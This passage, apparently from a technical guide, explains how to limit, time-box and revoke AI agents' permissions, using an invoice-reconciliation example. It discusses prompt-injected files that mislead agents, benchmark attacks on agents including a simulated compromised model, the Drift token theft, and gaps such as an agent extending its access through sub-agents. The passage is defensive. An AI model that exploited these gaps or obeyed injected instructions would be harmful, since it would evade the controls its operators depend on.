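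These figures measure how often a system interrupts people, not how fatigue affects their decisions after many interruptions. Progent's perfect result with manual approval came from a reviewer who examined the rules and removed bad ones, which a tired employee may not do. According to Rashidi, the YoloFS project reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. It found that users often had to choose between unrestricted access to files and a workflow that kept stopping for approval. Someone in that position might understandably switch the prompts off. But people file such reports when something has gone wrong, so the reports can't show how common that choice is or how often approval prevents harm.

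The most promising remedy is to ask users for approval less often and give them better information when asking. Zhou and Zhang recommend reusing an approval for further calls that belong to the same decision, and telling the user what additional access a request would permit and whether a less intrusive option exists. Xu also recommends showing the approver the competing minimal grants. Models need this help too. When six frontier models chose from lists of sufficient grants, they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures, which count operations, writes, services and administrative functions.

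The drawback of reusing approvals is that each "yes" covers more. MiniScope offers the user "Allow once", "Allow this session" and "Always allow". "Always allow" ends the interruptions by creating standing access. For the reconciliation, it seems reasonable to let the agents read within their scopes without asking and to require a separate approval for each payment above a set amount, even if some invoices must wait until morning.

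### The checker asks for suppliers:write

Suppose the checker finds that the bank account in a supplier's record differs from the one in the attached file. It concludes that the record is out of date and asks for suppliers:write to correct it. Neither the analyst nor the orchestrator holds that permission, and the checker's ceiling is suppliers:read, so the request fails every part of the intersection rule.

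A fixed ceiling would refuse the request. A classifier given "reconcile the invoices with the supplier records" might predict that the task needs write access, since reconciling can mean correcting as well as comparing. MiniScope would correctly calculate that the new plan needs suppliers:write and would ask the analyst. Her approval wouldn't help, because MiniScope makes calls with the user's credentials, and the supplier system would reject hers. Progent would classify the change as an expansion. If approval were automatic, its rules would then allow the call, and only the token's limits would stop it.

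The analyst shouldn't be able to approve the request at all. If she could, anyone could gain a permission by starting an agent and agreeing to whatever it asked for. The request has to go to someone who holds suppliers:write, who may well work for the logistics partner, since the partner keeps the records. With a Rich Authorization Request, that person could see roughly this:

```
{
  "type": "supplier_record_change",
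  "actions": ["update"],
  "identifier": "supplier-4471",
  "field": "bank_account",
  "old_value": "…7302",
  "new_value": "…9915"
}
```

If she approved it, she would become the user in a new delegation chain limited to this one change. The company would also have to raise the checker's ceiling to match. For a single correction, making the change herself is simpler, and delegating the work would be worthwhile only if there were hundreds of similar corrections.

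The details also give her reason to hesitate, because the new account number comes from a file that an outsider wrote, and sending false bank details is a common way to steal a payment. A permission system can show her exactly what the checker would change, but not whether the supplier really has a new account. To confirm that, she would have to call the supplier on a number she already has. Until then, the checker can report the discrepancy and the orchestrator can leave that invoice unpaid while the agents continue with the rest.

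## Limiting access in time over long runs

The orchestrator can't pay an invoice until it has matched the invoice with a supplier record, but under the arrangements described so far it holds payments:execute for all nine hours. The company can limit when the orchestrator has this permission. Narrowing the orchestrator's scope further won't solve the problem, because the task needs the permission for part of the night.

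### Just-in-time access

With just-in-time access, an agent gets a permission only when it asks for it and loses it soon afterwards. For the payments, this would work as follows:

1. The orchestrator requests payments:execute, naming the invoices it wants to pay and how long it needs.
2. The policy decision point checks the request against the intersection rule and against current facts, such as whether the task is still open and whether these invoices match their supplier records.
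3. If the request passes, the authorization server issues a token that expires after ten minutes.
4. The orchestrator makes the payments, and the enforcement point in front of the payment system checks the token each time.
5. The token expires, and the orchestrator has to make a new request before it can pay anything else.

If the payments take 20 minutes in total, the orchestrator can pay during about 4% of the run. For the rest of the night, it has no payment token to misuse, even if it follows a malicious instruction.

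The weak point is the check in step 2. A misled orchestrator can request a token as easily as one that is working properly, so a policy that approves all of the orchestrator's requests adds little more than a log entry. The decision has to depend on something the orchestrator can't create or alter, such as a separate system's record of matched invoices or a person's approval.

Tomašev and colleagues would reserve just-in-time access for high-stakes work. They would let agents keep standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo, provided the agents have, for example, a current safety certification or a good enough reputation score. In the reconciliation, the reader could then keep invoices:read all night while the orchestrator requested payments:execute as needed. This saves effort, but reading is harder to undo than it looks because nobody can take back leaked data.

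### Four clocks

When a company says its agents have short-lived access, it could mean any of four periods. Suppose the reconciliation runs from 19:00 to 04:00.

| Clock | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token lifetime | How long a service accepts one access token | Ten minutes |
| Session | How long the agent can get new tokens without a new login | 12 hours |
| Task | How long the work takes | Nine hours |
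| Consent | How long the user's agreement lasts | Until the analyst withdraws it |

Although each token expires after ten minutes, the orchestrator could keep getting new ones until 07:00, three hours after finishing its work, and the analyst's consent would let it start another session the next day. To prevent this, the company can tie the session and the consent to the task. The software that runs the agents notifies the authorization server when the reconciliation is over, and the server also sets a deadline of 05:00 in case that message never arrives.

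Some tasks last much longer than any reasonable session. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) gives the example of an agent that spends days or weeks preparing for a new employee by ordering hardware, creating accounts and enrolling her in benefits. South considers short-lived tokens tied to a user's session incompatible with such work and proposes giving the agent its own durable identity. South also warns that an attacker who took over this identity could act in several systems for a long time.

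However, a durable identity doesn't require durable permissions. The agent can use the same identity for three weeks and still have to request access to the benefits system on the one day it needs it.

### How standing access returns

A company can issue ten-minute access tokens and still give an agent standing access. The most common reason is the refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. If a refresh token lasts 90 days, the agent has 90 days of access, and so does a thief who copies the token and is able to use it.

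Renewal helps control access only if somebody or something makes a new decision each time. Software libraries often renew tokens in the background just before they expire. If the reader finishes the invoices at 02:00 but its process keeps running, its library may go on renewing invoices:read for the rest of the night. The server could instead check at each renewal whether the task is still open and whether the agent still needs every permission.

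The server can also make each refresh token valid for only one use and issue a new one with every renewal. If a thief and the agent both try to use the same token, the server can detect from the second attempt that two copies exist and cancel the whole series. But by then the thief may already have used the access.

Scheduled agents create standing access in another way. Suppose the company schedules the reconciliation for the last night of every month. The analyst won't be there to log in, so the scheduler stores a credential that works without her. The run needs access for nine of the 720 hours in a 30-day month, so the credential is idle almost 99% of the time. It might also keep working after the analyst moves to another department. A safer scheduler would store only the right to start the task and would request access at 19:00 on the night of the run, when the server could check that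 she still had the necessary permissions.

Credentials can also stay valid after the agent that used them has finished. When the parser ends, copies of its token may remain in a temporary file, a log or the memory of the program that started it. That program should delete them, but it may crash first. A leftover ten-minute token soon expires, but an API key, a fixed secret that many services accept instead of a token, may work until somebody cancels it.

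### The price of a shorter lifetime

Many access tokens are self-contained, so a service can verify the signature and read the expiry time without contacting the server that issued the token. A service that makes only these checks cannot detect that the company has withdrawn the agent's access. In Computer Weekly's *Why AI agents are triggering a rethink of enterprise identity*, Jacob Connell of the security company Quorum Cyber writes that platforms traditionally accepted a token until it expired, sometimes for days, without rechecking the holder's status.

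If a token has lifetime L and the company withdraws access at time t after issuing it, the token stays usable for

L − t

The longest possible exposure is therefore L. If withdrawals fall evenly over the token's lifetime, the average is L/2.

A 12-hour token issued at 19:00 works until 07:00. If the company withdraws access at 20:00, the token stays usable for another eleven hours. With ten-minute tokens, the server would refuse the next renewal and access would end by 20:10. But each agent would need 54 tokens over nine hours, and four agents active throughout would need 216.

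| Token lifetime | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Tokens per agent | Tokens for four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 54 | 216 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 9 | 36 |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 7.5 hours | 1 | 4 |

The average for the 12-hour token is more than L/2 because the run lasts only nine hours. A withdrawal during the run comes on average 4.5 hours after the server issues the token, so the token stays valid for another 7.5 hours. The last column is an upper limit, since the parser runs for only a few minutes.

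The load on the server is unlikely to be a problem. It would issue 216 tokens at an average of one every two and a half minutes, and even 10,000 agents working at once would need only about 17 tokens a second. Failures are a better reason to avoid very short lifetimes. Suppose that one request in 1,000 fails at random and the agents don't retry. The chance that at least one of 216 requests fails is

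1 − 0.999²¹⁶ ≈ 19%

compared with 3.5% for 36 one-hour tokens. A single retry would reduce the 19% to about 0.02%, but retries don't help if the server is down for longer than the agents can wait. If agents renew only when their tokens expire, an outage of more than ten minutes stops all of them. Renewing after five minutes would let them survive any outage shorter than five minutes, at the cost of doubling the number of tokens to 432.

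On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, a program gets temporary credentials by assuming a role, which is a set of permissions. According to AWS, these credentials last one hour by default, but a program can request as little as 15 minutes or, if the role's settings allow it, as much as 12 hours. With 15-minute credentials, an agent would need at least 36 sets to cover the nine-hour run.

How long a token should last depends partly on what else protects it. IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists, notes that the choice of lifetime matters for organisations that can't revoke tokens in real time. AARC acknowledges that users, operators and security experts disagree about the best lifetimes. Its *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes* (2026), a guideline for research infrastructures, advises weighing how well a token is protected, how much harm its loss would cause and what other safeguards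 exist. By these criteria, the orchestrator's payment token should expire sooner than the reader's token for invoices.

South considers time limits poorly suited to fast agents and suggests limiting the number of operations instead. At ten requests a second, an agent could make 6,000 requests before a ten-minute token expired. If the orchestrator has 40 invoices to pay, the server could issue a token that permits 40 payments, and the payment system would keep count. This limits the number of payments even if revoking the token takes effect late, but the token also needs a limit on the amount, since one large payment could do more damage than 40 small ones.

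### When a sub-agent's time runs out

A sub-agent's access shouldn't last longer than its parent's:

expiry(parser) ≤ expiry(checker) ≤ expiry(orchestrator)

A sub-agent's access should expire no later than its parent's. Otherwise, an agent about to lose access could start a sub-agent with a later expiry time and continue through it. Macaroons enforce this rule automatically, but with token exchange the company has to configure the server to apply it.

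The rule can interrupt legitimate work. Suppose the parser needs five minutes to read a file, and the checker starts it at a random moment during the life of the checker's ten-minute token. Half the time, the checker's token has less than five minutes left, so the parser's token expires before the parser finishes. The checker can avoid this by renewing its own token first, but a 12-minute job would still outlast the new token.

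For longer jobs, the company can apply the rule to the task's deadline instead of the parent's current token. If the orchestrator's access ends at 05:00, each sub-agent may renew its own tokens until 05:00. The parser could then keep working after the checker loses its access, unless the server also checks the parent's status at each renewal.

AWS sets a fixed limit on a similar process called role chaining, in which a program uses one role's credentials to assume another role. The new credentials last at most one hour, and a request for longer fails even if the second role normally allows 12 hours. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, the limit doesn't apply to applications that get their permissions through roles on EC2, Amazon's rented virtual servers. The limit doesn't depend on how much time the first credentials have left, so it doesn't by itself stop the second set from outlasting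 them.

This limit has caused failures. GitLab's *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour* describes automated jobs that store files on AWS through a chained role. Jobs with a timeout of more than one hour couldn't upload their files because AWS rejected the requested session length. GitLab fixed this by capping the requested length at one hour.

A token that expires between two related steps can cause more trouble than one refused at the start. If the orchestrator pays an invoice but its token for the invoice system expires before it can mark the invoice as paid, the invoice stays open and the next run might pay it again. To prevent this, the orchestrator should check before it starts that its tokens for the payment and invoice systems both have enough time left. It should also give each payment a unique reference so that the payment system can reject a duplicate.

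### When the approver is asleep

Some requests for access need a person's decision, but the analyst is asleep during the reconciliation. Before she leaves, she can approve a limited range of actions, such as payments of up to €2,000 each to existing suppliers, with a total limit of €30,000 and an end time of 05:00. The total deserves the most thought because it is the most that a misled orchestrator could spend under her approval.

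South describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol applies this idea to purchases. The user's instructions go into a signed record called an Intent Mandate. When the agent finds something to buy, the user normally approves it by signing a second record, the Cart Mandate. If the user has authorised the task in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate on their behalf, but only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. An investigator can later compare the two records.

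For anything outside those limits, the agent can ask for approval through another channel. Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, lets the orchestrator send a request to the authorization server, which notifies the analyst on her phone. The request can include a short explanation of the proposed action. The orchestrator can continue with other invoices while it waits. Depending on the configuration, it checks periodically for an answer, receives a notice that one is ready, or receives the answer itself.

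With CIBA, a request can reach someone who isn't at her computer, but she still has to be awake to answer. The company could send the request to a colleague on night duty, if that colleague has the authority to approve it. If nobody can answer before morning, the orchestrator needs a safe way to stop.

To stop safely, the orchestrator saves a record of which invoices it has paid, which ones are waiting and what it needs for each, then ends its session. The record mustn't contain tokens that still work, or the file would become standing access. When the analyst approves the remaining payments at 08:00, the orchestrator requests new tokens and checks that the invoices are still unpaid before it continues. Delaying three of 40 invoices by a few hours will probably cost the company very little. Stopping is harder for a task that would leave a system unusable halfway through, such as moving a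 live database, and a person should approve the whole task before it begins.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

The theft of an AI agent's tokens in August 2025 showed how much damage standing access can do. Many businesses had connected Drift, Salesloft's chat agent for websites, to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases. The attackers stole the OAuth tokens Drift used for these connections, so they didn't need to trick the agent.

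According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code and added a guest user, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, dates the Salesforce thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other services. On 9 August, they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the Drift application's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially said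 that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Google advised treating every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, The Hacker News had counted 22 companies that confirmed an impact. One of them, the security company Palo Alto Networks, said in *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) that the attackers had reached mostly business contacts, internal sales account data and basic case data. Elastic, a search software company, found no impact on its Salesforce system but found that the email integration had exposed one account.

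Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure, published the most detailed timeline. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce system at 22:14 on 12 August. They returned several times to study the data, and on 17 August they exported the text of the company's support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, although it saw no sign of misuse.

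Shorter access tokens wouldn't have been enough. The final export would have finished before a single ten-minute token expired, and the attackers could have used a stolen refresh token to get more. Larsen and colleagues recommend setting session timeouts in Salesforce, which limit how long an attacker can use one session but don't necessarily stop them from starting another. A limit on the number of records could have stopped the export, but a limit on the number of operations would not have, because the attackers needed only one bulk job.

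Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. About 109 hours passed between the attackers' first login and the end of their export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance (109 of 168 hours) of falling in that period. A replacement in that period could have blocked the final export, though not necessarily the earlier queries. It would have failed if the attackers could take the new secret from Drift. This was a real possibility, because Salesloft's summary of the investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September.

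Removing unnecessary access would have been more reliable. Sophos (2025) reported that Secureworks, a security company it had acquired, shut down Drift and all its integrations in April, months before the thefts. Sophos itself had installed Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce. A business that used the connection every day had to keep it, and a chat agent that answers visitors at all hours can't wait for an administrator to approve each conversation. But such a business could have let Drift look up individual records at any time and required separate, just-in-time approval for bulk exports.

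The credentials in the stolen data also needed expiry dates. On 9 August, the attackers tested a Cloudflare customer's API token, but it wasn't valid. Any other key that a customer had pasted into a support case was useful to the attackers only if it still worked.

After the theft, Salesloft shortened sessions on its internal systems and reduced privileges. It could invalidate the affected OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other applications with API keys had to revoke each key themselves in those applications. The central revocation on 20 August came three days after the attackers had finished stealing data from Cloudflare.

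## Re-evaluating and revoking access while agents are running

A narrow, short-lived token still reflects what the company knew when the authorization server issued it. During a nine-hour run, the parser may open a malicious file, or somebody may cancel the task. The company then has to change what its agents can do before their tokens expire. It can check each request against current information, withdraw access altogether, or do both.

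### What a decision about an agent can take into account

The parser is too new to have any past behaviour to check, but the policy decision point can look up what the four agents have already done in that night's run, how much of a shared limit they have used, and which delegations led to the request. It can also check whether the parser's parent agent is still working normally.

The source of the data an agent has read also matters. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that track it. Fides labels data by confidentiality and integrity and updates the labels throughout the agent's loop. CaMeL separates planning from data processing and uses an interpreter to track each value's source and apply policies when the agent calls a tool. In the reconciliation, a label could show that a bank account number came from an outsider's file, and the payment system could refuse to use it. This works only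 if the label stays attached through every summary and message. If the checker rewrites the parser's report and the software drops the label, the number will appear to come from the company's own records.

Even a reliable source has authority over only some decisions. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". An attacker can't fit an injected instruction into that answer, but a "yes" could still lead the workflow to send confidential data out of the company. The system therefore has to check that whoever answered has the right to approve the release.

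### Permitted actions that combine into a forbidden result

An agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. A decision point that evaluates each request separately would allow both steps. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a model in which each decision also depends on what has already happened in the session.

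In this model, a scope has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (C), and a list of action types that it may not combine within one session (X). When one agent delegates to another, the system merges the parent's scope with the scope for the child's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, C₁ ∩ C₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The first three parts can only shrink and the list of forbidden combinations can only grow, so an agent can't escape a ban by starting a sub-agent. Software outside the language model records every type of action taken in the session. If the list forbids both reading confidential data and sending external email in the same session, the system blocks the email once an agent has read such data. A ban can also cover a longer sequence of actions in a fixed order. Muruaga uses such a ban to catch an agent that reads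 a document, writes its contents somewhere else and then sends them to an internal recipient.

The model also sets budgets, such as limits on the depth of delegation and the number of irreversible effects. A sub-agent inherits its parent's usage, so if the orchestrator may make 40 payments and has made 38, a new sub-agent starts with two left. For sub-agents that work at the same time, Zhou and Zhang recommend that each reserve part of a shared limit before it acts, and that the system check the limit and make the reservation in one indivisible step.

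Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, provided that the list of forbidden outcomes is complete, the system admits actions one at a time, and the list stays fixed during the session. The first condition is the hardest to meet. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, the complete list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

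A second test assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call in 609 task-and-attack pairs from AgentDojo. The defence reduced the success rate of attempts to leak data or money from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. The defence is much weaker against harm that takes only one action. In InjecAgent, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks still succeeded because each used a single action within the agent's scope.

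The protection also prevented some legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused those actions. With approvals, the rate fell most on tasks that used the chat service Slack, from 73.0% to 60.0%, and with refusals it fell most on banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0%.

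In the reconciliation, a reasonable ban can block legitimate work. Suppose the company wants to prevent the orchestrator from raising the amount on an invoice and then paying it, so it forbids combining invoices:write with payments:execute. The orchestrator pays the first invoice and then can't mark it as paid. If the company forbids only a write followed by a payment, the orchestrator can mark the first invoice as paid but can't pay the second. Splitting invoices:write into "change amount" and "mark as paid" fixes this, but correcting one amount still blocks every later payment that night, because the ban applies to types of action rather than individual invoices.

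An attacker can also read data in one session and send it in another. Muruaga's model allows this because its history ends with the session. Zhou and Zhang mention a system called GAAP that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, which would help with a monthly reconciliation.

All of Muruaga's benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga designed the additional attacks that adapt to the defence. But the experiments show that the checks can be fast. On an idle laptop, 99% of decisions took at most 0.24 milliseconds, excluding network delays.

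### Agent-ZTA and the effect of a security event

A record of past actions doesn't tell the decision point that an agent has been compromised. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose rules for using such news anywhere in a delegation chain. They distinguish the most that an agent may do, D, from what it may do at time t:

E(t) ⊆ D

D depends on the path through which the agent received its authority, and it can't exceed what any link in that path allows. E(t) is the part of D that the agent can currently use. A security event can shrink E(t) without changing D or invalidating the agent's token. If the agent recovers, E(t) can grow again, up to D.

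Every request goes through six steps:

1. The policy enforcement point intercepts the request, and the decision point verifies the agent's identity and its delegation path.
2. The decision point refuses the request if the operation isn't in D.
3. The company's policy determines which agents further up the path matter for this operation.
4. The decision point reads the latest accepted reports on the requesting agent, on those ancestors and on the affected branch of the work. If a required report is missing, too old or unverifiable, it refuses the request.
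5. It applies the restrictions that the policy attaches to those reports.
6. The enforcement point carries out the operation only if every check has passed. The next request starts again at step 1.

The reports come from monitoring systems outside the agents, because a compromised agent could falsely report that it is healthy. A branch can be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode. Restricted mode allows fewer operations. Jail mode excludes sensitive operations and may allow none. Jail mode only limits permissions, so a company that wants to isolate the agent's process needs a separate sandbox.

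A change in one agent can affect agents both above and below it in the chain. If the orchestrator's condition deteriorates, the policy can stop the checker from performing sensitive operations, even though nothing is wrong with the checker. If the parser is compromised, the system reassesses any ancestor's actions that depend on the parser's work. It doesn't treat the ancestors as compromised, so they can carry on with unrelated work.

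Suppose the parser opens a supplier's file at 01:10, and a minute later an external scanner finds hidden instructions in it. The scanner reports the parser as compromised. The system verifies where the report came from and how old it is, then assigns it to the branch that handles this supplier's invoice. Under a policy that puts the branch in jail mode and allows only reading there, the agents' permissions would change as follows:

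| Agent | Delegated bound D | Usable for this invoice | Usable for other invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Reading the attached file | Nothing, since the policy bars a compromised agent | Not applicable |
| Checker | suppliers:read | suppliers:read | suppliers:read |
| Orchestrator | invoices:read, invoices:write, suppliers:read, payments:execute | invoices:read, suppliers:read | All four |
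| Reader | invoices:read | invoices:read | invoices:read |

If the orchestrator tries to pay this supplier at 01:12, the request passes step 2 because payments:execute is in D, but it fails at step 5. A payment to another supplier goes through. A stricter policy could stop all payments until morning.

This outcome depends on knowing which payment relies on the parser's file. The payment's delegation path runs from the analyst to the orchestrator and doesn't include the parser, so the connection has to come from the request's context. Khan and Syed assume that the system can authenticate this context but don't explain how to make the connection. If the orchestrator supplied the connection, a misled orchestrator could attribute the payment to a different invoice. An independent record of which file the company matched to each invoice would be safer.

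The rule on missing reports can stop legitimate work. Suppose each payment requires a report on the orchestrator that is no more than five minutes old. If the monitor fails at 02:00, payments stop by 02:05, while the reader can continue because it doesn't need that report. An attacker who can silence the monitor can delay payments, but silencing it alone won't get a payment approved.

Khan and Syed's paper contains definitions, arguments for five security properties and worked decisions, but no experiment. Some of the properties follow almost directly from the definitions. For example, E(t) can't exceed D because the system calculates it by removing operations from D. The paper doesn't measure how quickly restrictions take effect, how often false alarms stop legitimate work or how often the rules contain an attack. Khan and Syed acknowledge that a general policy engine could use the same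 information if somebody supplied it, and that only a direct comparison could show whether Agent-ZTA does better. For now, Agent-ZTA is a specification that a company could test, and its value would depend heavily on monitors that the paper assumes.

### Revoking an agent, a branch or a link

Agent-ZTA restricts how an agent uses its authority but leaves the delegation in place. Revocation removes the delegation, so the company must then work out which other agents lose access.

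*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) addresses this problem in IBM's System R, a database whose users could grant one another privileges on tables. Revoking a grant has the same result as if the grant had never been made. If A grants a privilege to X, X grants it to Y, and A then revokes X's privilege, Y loses it too. But if X had also received the privilege from an independent source before passing it on, X and Y both keep it.

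The system uses timestamps to apply this rule. In one example, B grants X the right to delete rows at time 20, X passes it to Y at time 25, and C also grants it to X at time 30. If B revokes its grant at time 35, X can still delete rows because of C's grant, but Y can't, because B was X's only source at time 25. The timestamps also prevent two users from keeping a revoked privilege by granting it to each other.

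The company won't always want recursive revocation. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a form that doesn't cascade. This could be useful when a checker has crashed but its parser is still doing useful work, although the company would then have to decide who is responsible for the parser.

In the reconciliation, each agent has one parent, so recursive revocation is simple. It is harder when agents share a sub-agent. Suppose a tax agent running the same night also delegates work to the reader. If the orchestrator withdraws its delegation, a rule that stops everything below the orchestrator will also interrupt the tax work.

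Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose access when somebody revokes a single link e in a delegation graph G:

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that have a valid path of delegations from a trusted starting point. The formula selects the agents that had such a path before the revocation but not after. The reader agent still has a path through the tax agent, so it keeps its access.

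A program must calculate the effects of simultaneous revocations together. If the orchestrator and the tax agent both withdraw their delegations, the reader should lose access. But a program that checks each withdrawal separately will find another path both times and leave the reader's access in place. In tests on random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

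They also tested VERA on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Thirteen included a shared agent. In all 320 test revocations where the shared agent had another parent, VERA preserved its access, while cascading revocation removed it. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves, so the results confirm that the method works but don't show how often companies share agents in this way.

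Keeping access through another path isn't always right. Liu and colleagues intend their rule for withdrawing one delegation, and they consider broader revocation appropriate when, for instance, a key is compromised. With the tax agent also using the reader, the company's options would be:

| Reason | What the company revokes | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator is compromised | The parent agent | Orchestrator, checker and parser; the reader keeps its tax work |
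| The supplier check is no longer needed | One branch | Checker and parser |
| The orchestrator no longer needs the reader | One link | Nobody altogether; the reader keeps its tax work |
| The reader is compromised | The reader itself | Reader, for both tasks |

In the first and third cases, the reader still holds invoices:read and could keep using it for the reconciliation. Griffiths and Wade anticipated this problem and let users label a grant. Revoking a labelled grant also removes later grants with the same label, even if the person who made them also has the privilege from another source. Agent-ZTA gets a similar result by tying every request to one delegation path. The company could put a task identifier in each token and have the invoice service refuse requests for a task that has ended.

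### Telling services about a revocation

A revocation protects the invoices only once the invoice service knows about it. VERA doesn't cover delivery, but Liu and colleagues suggest a way to estimate how many operations an agent can still carry out in the meantime:

v × (TTL + δ)

Here v is the number of operations per second, TTL is how long the service relies on stored information, and δ is how long the revocation takes to arrive. If an agent makes ten requests a second, the service relies on each stored answer for 60 seconds, and the revocation takes five seconds to arrive, the agent can make up to 650 requests after the company revokes its access.

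With token introspection, the service sends the agent's token to the authorization server to check whether it is still valid. Checking before every request detects a revocation almost immediately, but the server has to handle a large number of checks. With pushed signals, the server sends a message when something changes. The Shared Signals Framework specifies how organisations set up and deliver such messages. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines particular messages, such as notices that a session has ended or that a user's credentials have changed.

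The difference in load can be very large. Suppose all four agents make ten requests a second for nine hours, each to one service:

| Method | Messages during the run | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection before every request | 1,296,000 queries | Almost none |
| Introspection with answers stored for one minute | 2,160 queries | Up to one minute |
| Pushed signals | One per affected service for each change | Delivery time, or no limit if the message is lost |

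If an introspection query fails, the service gets no answer and can refuse the request. A lost push signal is harder to detect, because the service also receives no signal when nothing is wrong. Regular test messages can reveal a broken connection, and short token lifetimes limit the damage from a single lost message. For the reconciliation, the company could use pushed signals for reading and introspection before each payment, which would add only 40 queries for 40 payments.

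Introspection has been an internet standard since 2015, but the OpenID Foundation approved the final versions of the Shared Signals Framework and CAEP only in September 2025. A company can't assume that every service its agents use will accept the newer signals. CAEP's messages mainly describe user sessions, credentials and devices. CAEP has no standard message for the end of the orchestrator's delegation to the reader, so the authorization server would have to work out which agents are affected and send a message about each one.

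### What revocation cannot undo

The effect of revoking an agent's access depends on how far the operation has progressed. Zhou and Zhang point out that blocking a data source stops an agent from reading more data but not from using data it has already stored. If the parser has put a supplier's bank details in a working file, the company has to find and delete that file or control who can use it. If an agent has sent the details to an outsider, changing its permissions will not get them back.

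Queued operations are easy to overlook. The orchestrator may have submitted a payment at 01:09 that the bank will process at 06:00. Revoking the orchestrator's token at 01:11 doesn't cancel that payment, because the bank has already accepted it. The company has to ask the bank to cancel it, and some services don't offer cancellation.

A timeout in the payment system also leaves the orchestrator unsure whether the payment went through. Revoking access prevents another attempt but doesn't reveal whether the first succeeded. Until the company finds out, it should count the payment against the night's limit, since otherwise another agent could spend the same money.

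A unique reference for each payment catches only a repeated request, but Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may change its plan after a timeout instead of resending the request. The orchestrator might split a payment of €1,840 into two, or use a different tool. The new requests would have new references, so the payment system would probably treat them as new payments. Attaching the reference to the invoice would be safer, because no new plan could then produce a second full payment for the same debt.

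A sub-agent can also keep following a plan that its parent has abandoned. If the orchestrator decides at 02:30 to leave a disputed invoice until morning, the checker may keep retrieving records for that invoice with a valid token. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent time-limited tokens for a subtask and withdraws them when the subtask closes. This ends the checker's access if the orchestrator closes the subtask when it changes its plan.

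Conditions can change even between the check and the action, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. System R had this gap by design because Griffiths and Wade expected users to access tables often and revoke privileges rarely. The system checked a user's privileges on a table once per transaction and stored the result, so a later revocation took effect only when the transaction ended. This saves work and is sensible for short transactions, but a nine-hour run shouldn't count as one transaction.

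Rashidi gives a recent example from Claude Code. When a user opened an unfamiliar project, versions before 1.0.111 could run code from the project before she answered the prompt about whether she trusted it. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

In the reconciliation, somebody might change the bank account in a supplier's record after the decision point approves a payment but before the payment system reads the record. The money would then go to a different account under the same supplier name. A Rich Authorization Request that includes the account number would prevent this, provided that the payment system checks it against the actual payment. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that takes this approach to protected objects in general. It determines exactly which object a request refers to before deciding, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object.

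### The dispute over intent

An agent with a valid identity, a valid token and sufficient scope can still do something the user never wanted. Some critics conclude that zero trust fails for agents because it verifies credentials when it should check the purpose of a request. Miller's Zero-Trust Intent Protocol is one attempt to include purpose in the access decision by tying a token to the user's statement of what she wants.

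Others object that purpose is too easy to manipulate. Zhou and Zhang argue that context can inform a decision without granting authority. Khan and Syed keep decisions outside the language model and allow context to remove operations from D but not add them. On this view, nothing an agent reads or concludes during a run should expand its permissions.

Muruaga's experiments offer some evidence that checking purpose helps. Muruaga's model compares each action with a task description that the user or company fixes before the session. In the tests with a compromised model, this check was the main reason that the success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attempts to delete things and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to alter data. But 18 attacks of all kinds succeeded, and 14 of those used a type of action that the user's task also required. For example, an attacker could add a calendar event when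 the user's task involved writing to the calendar.

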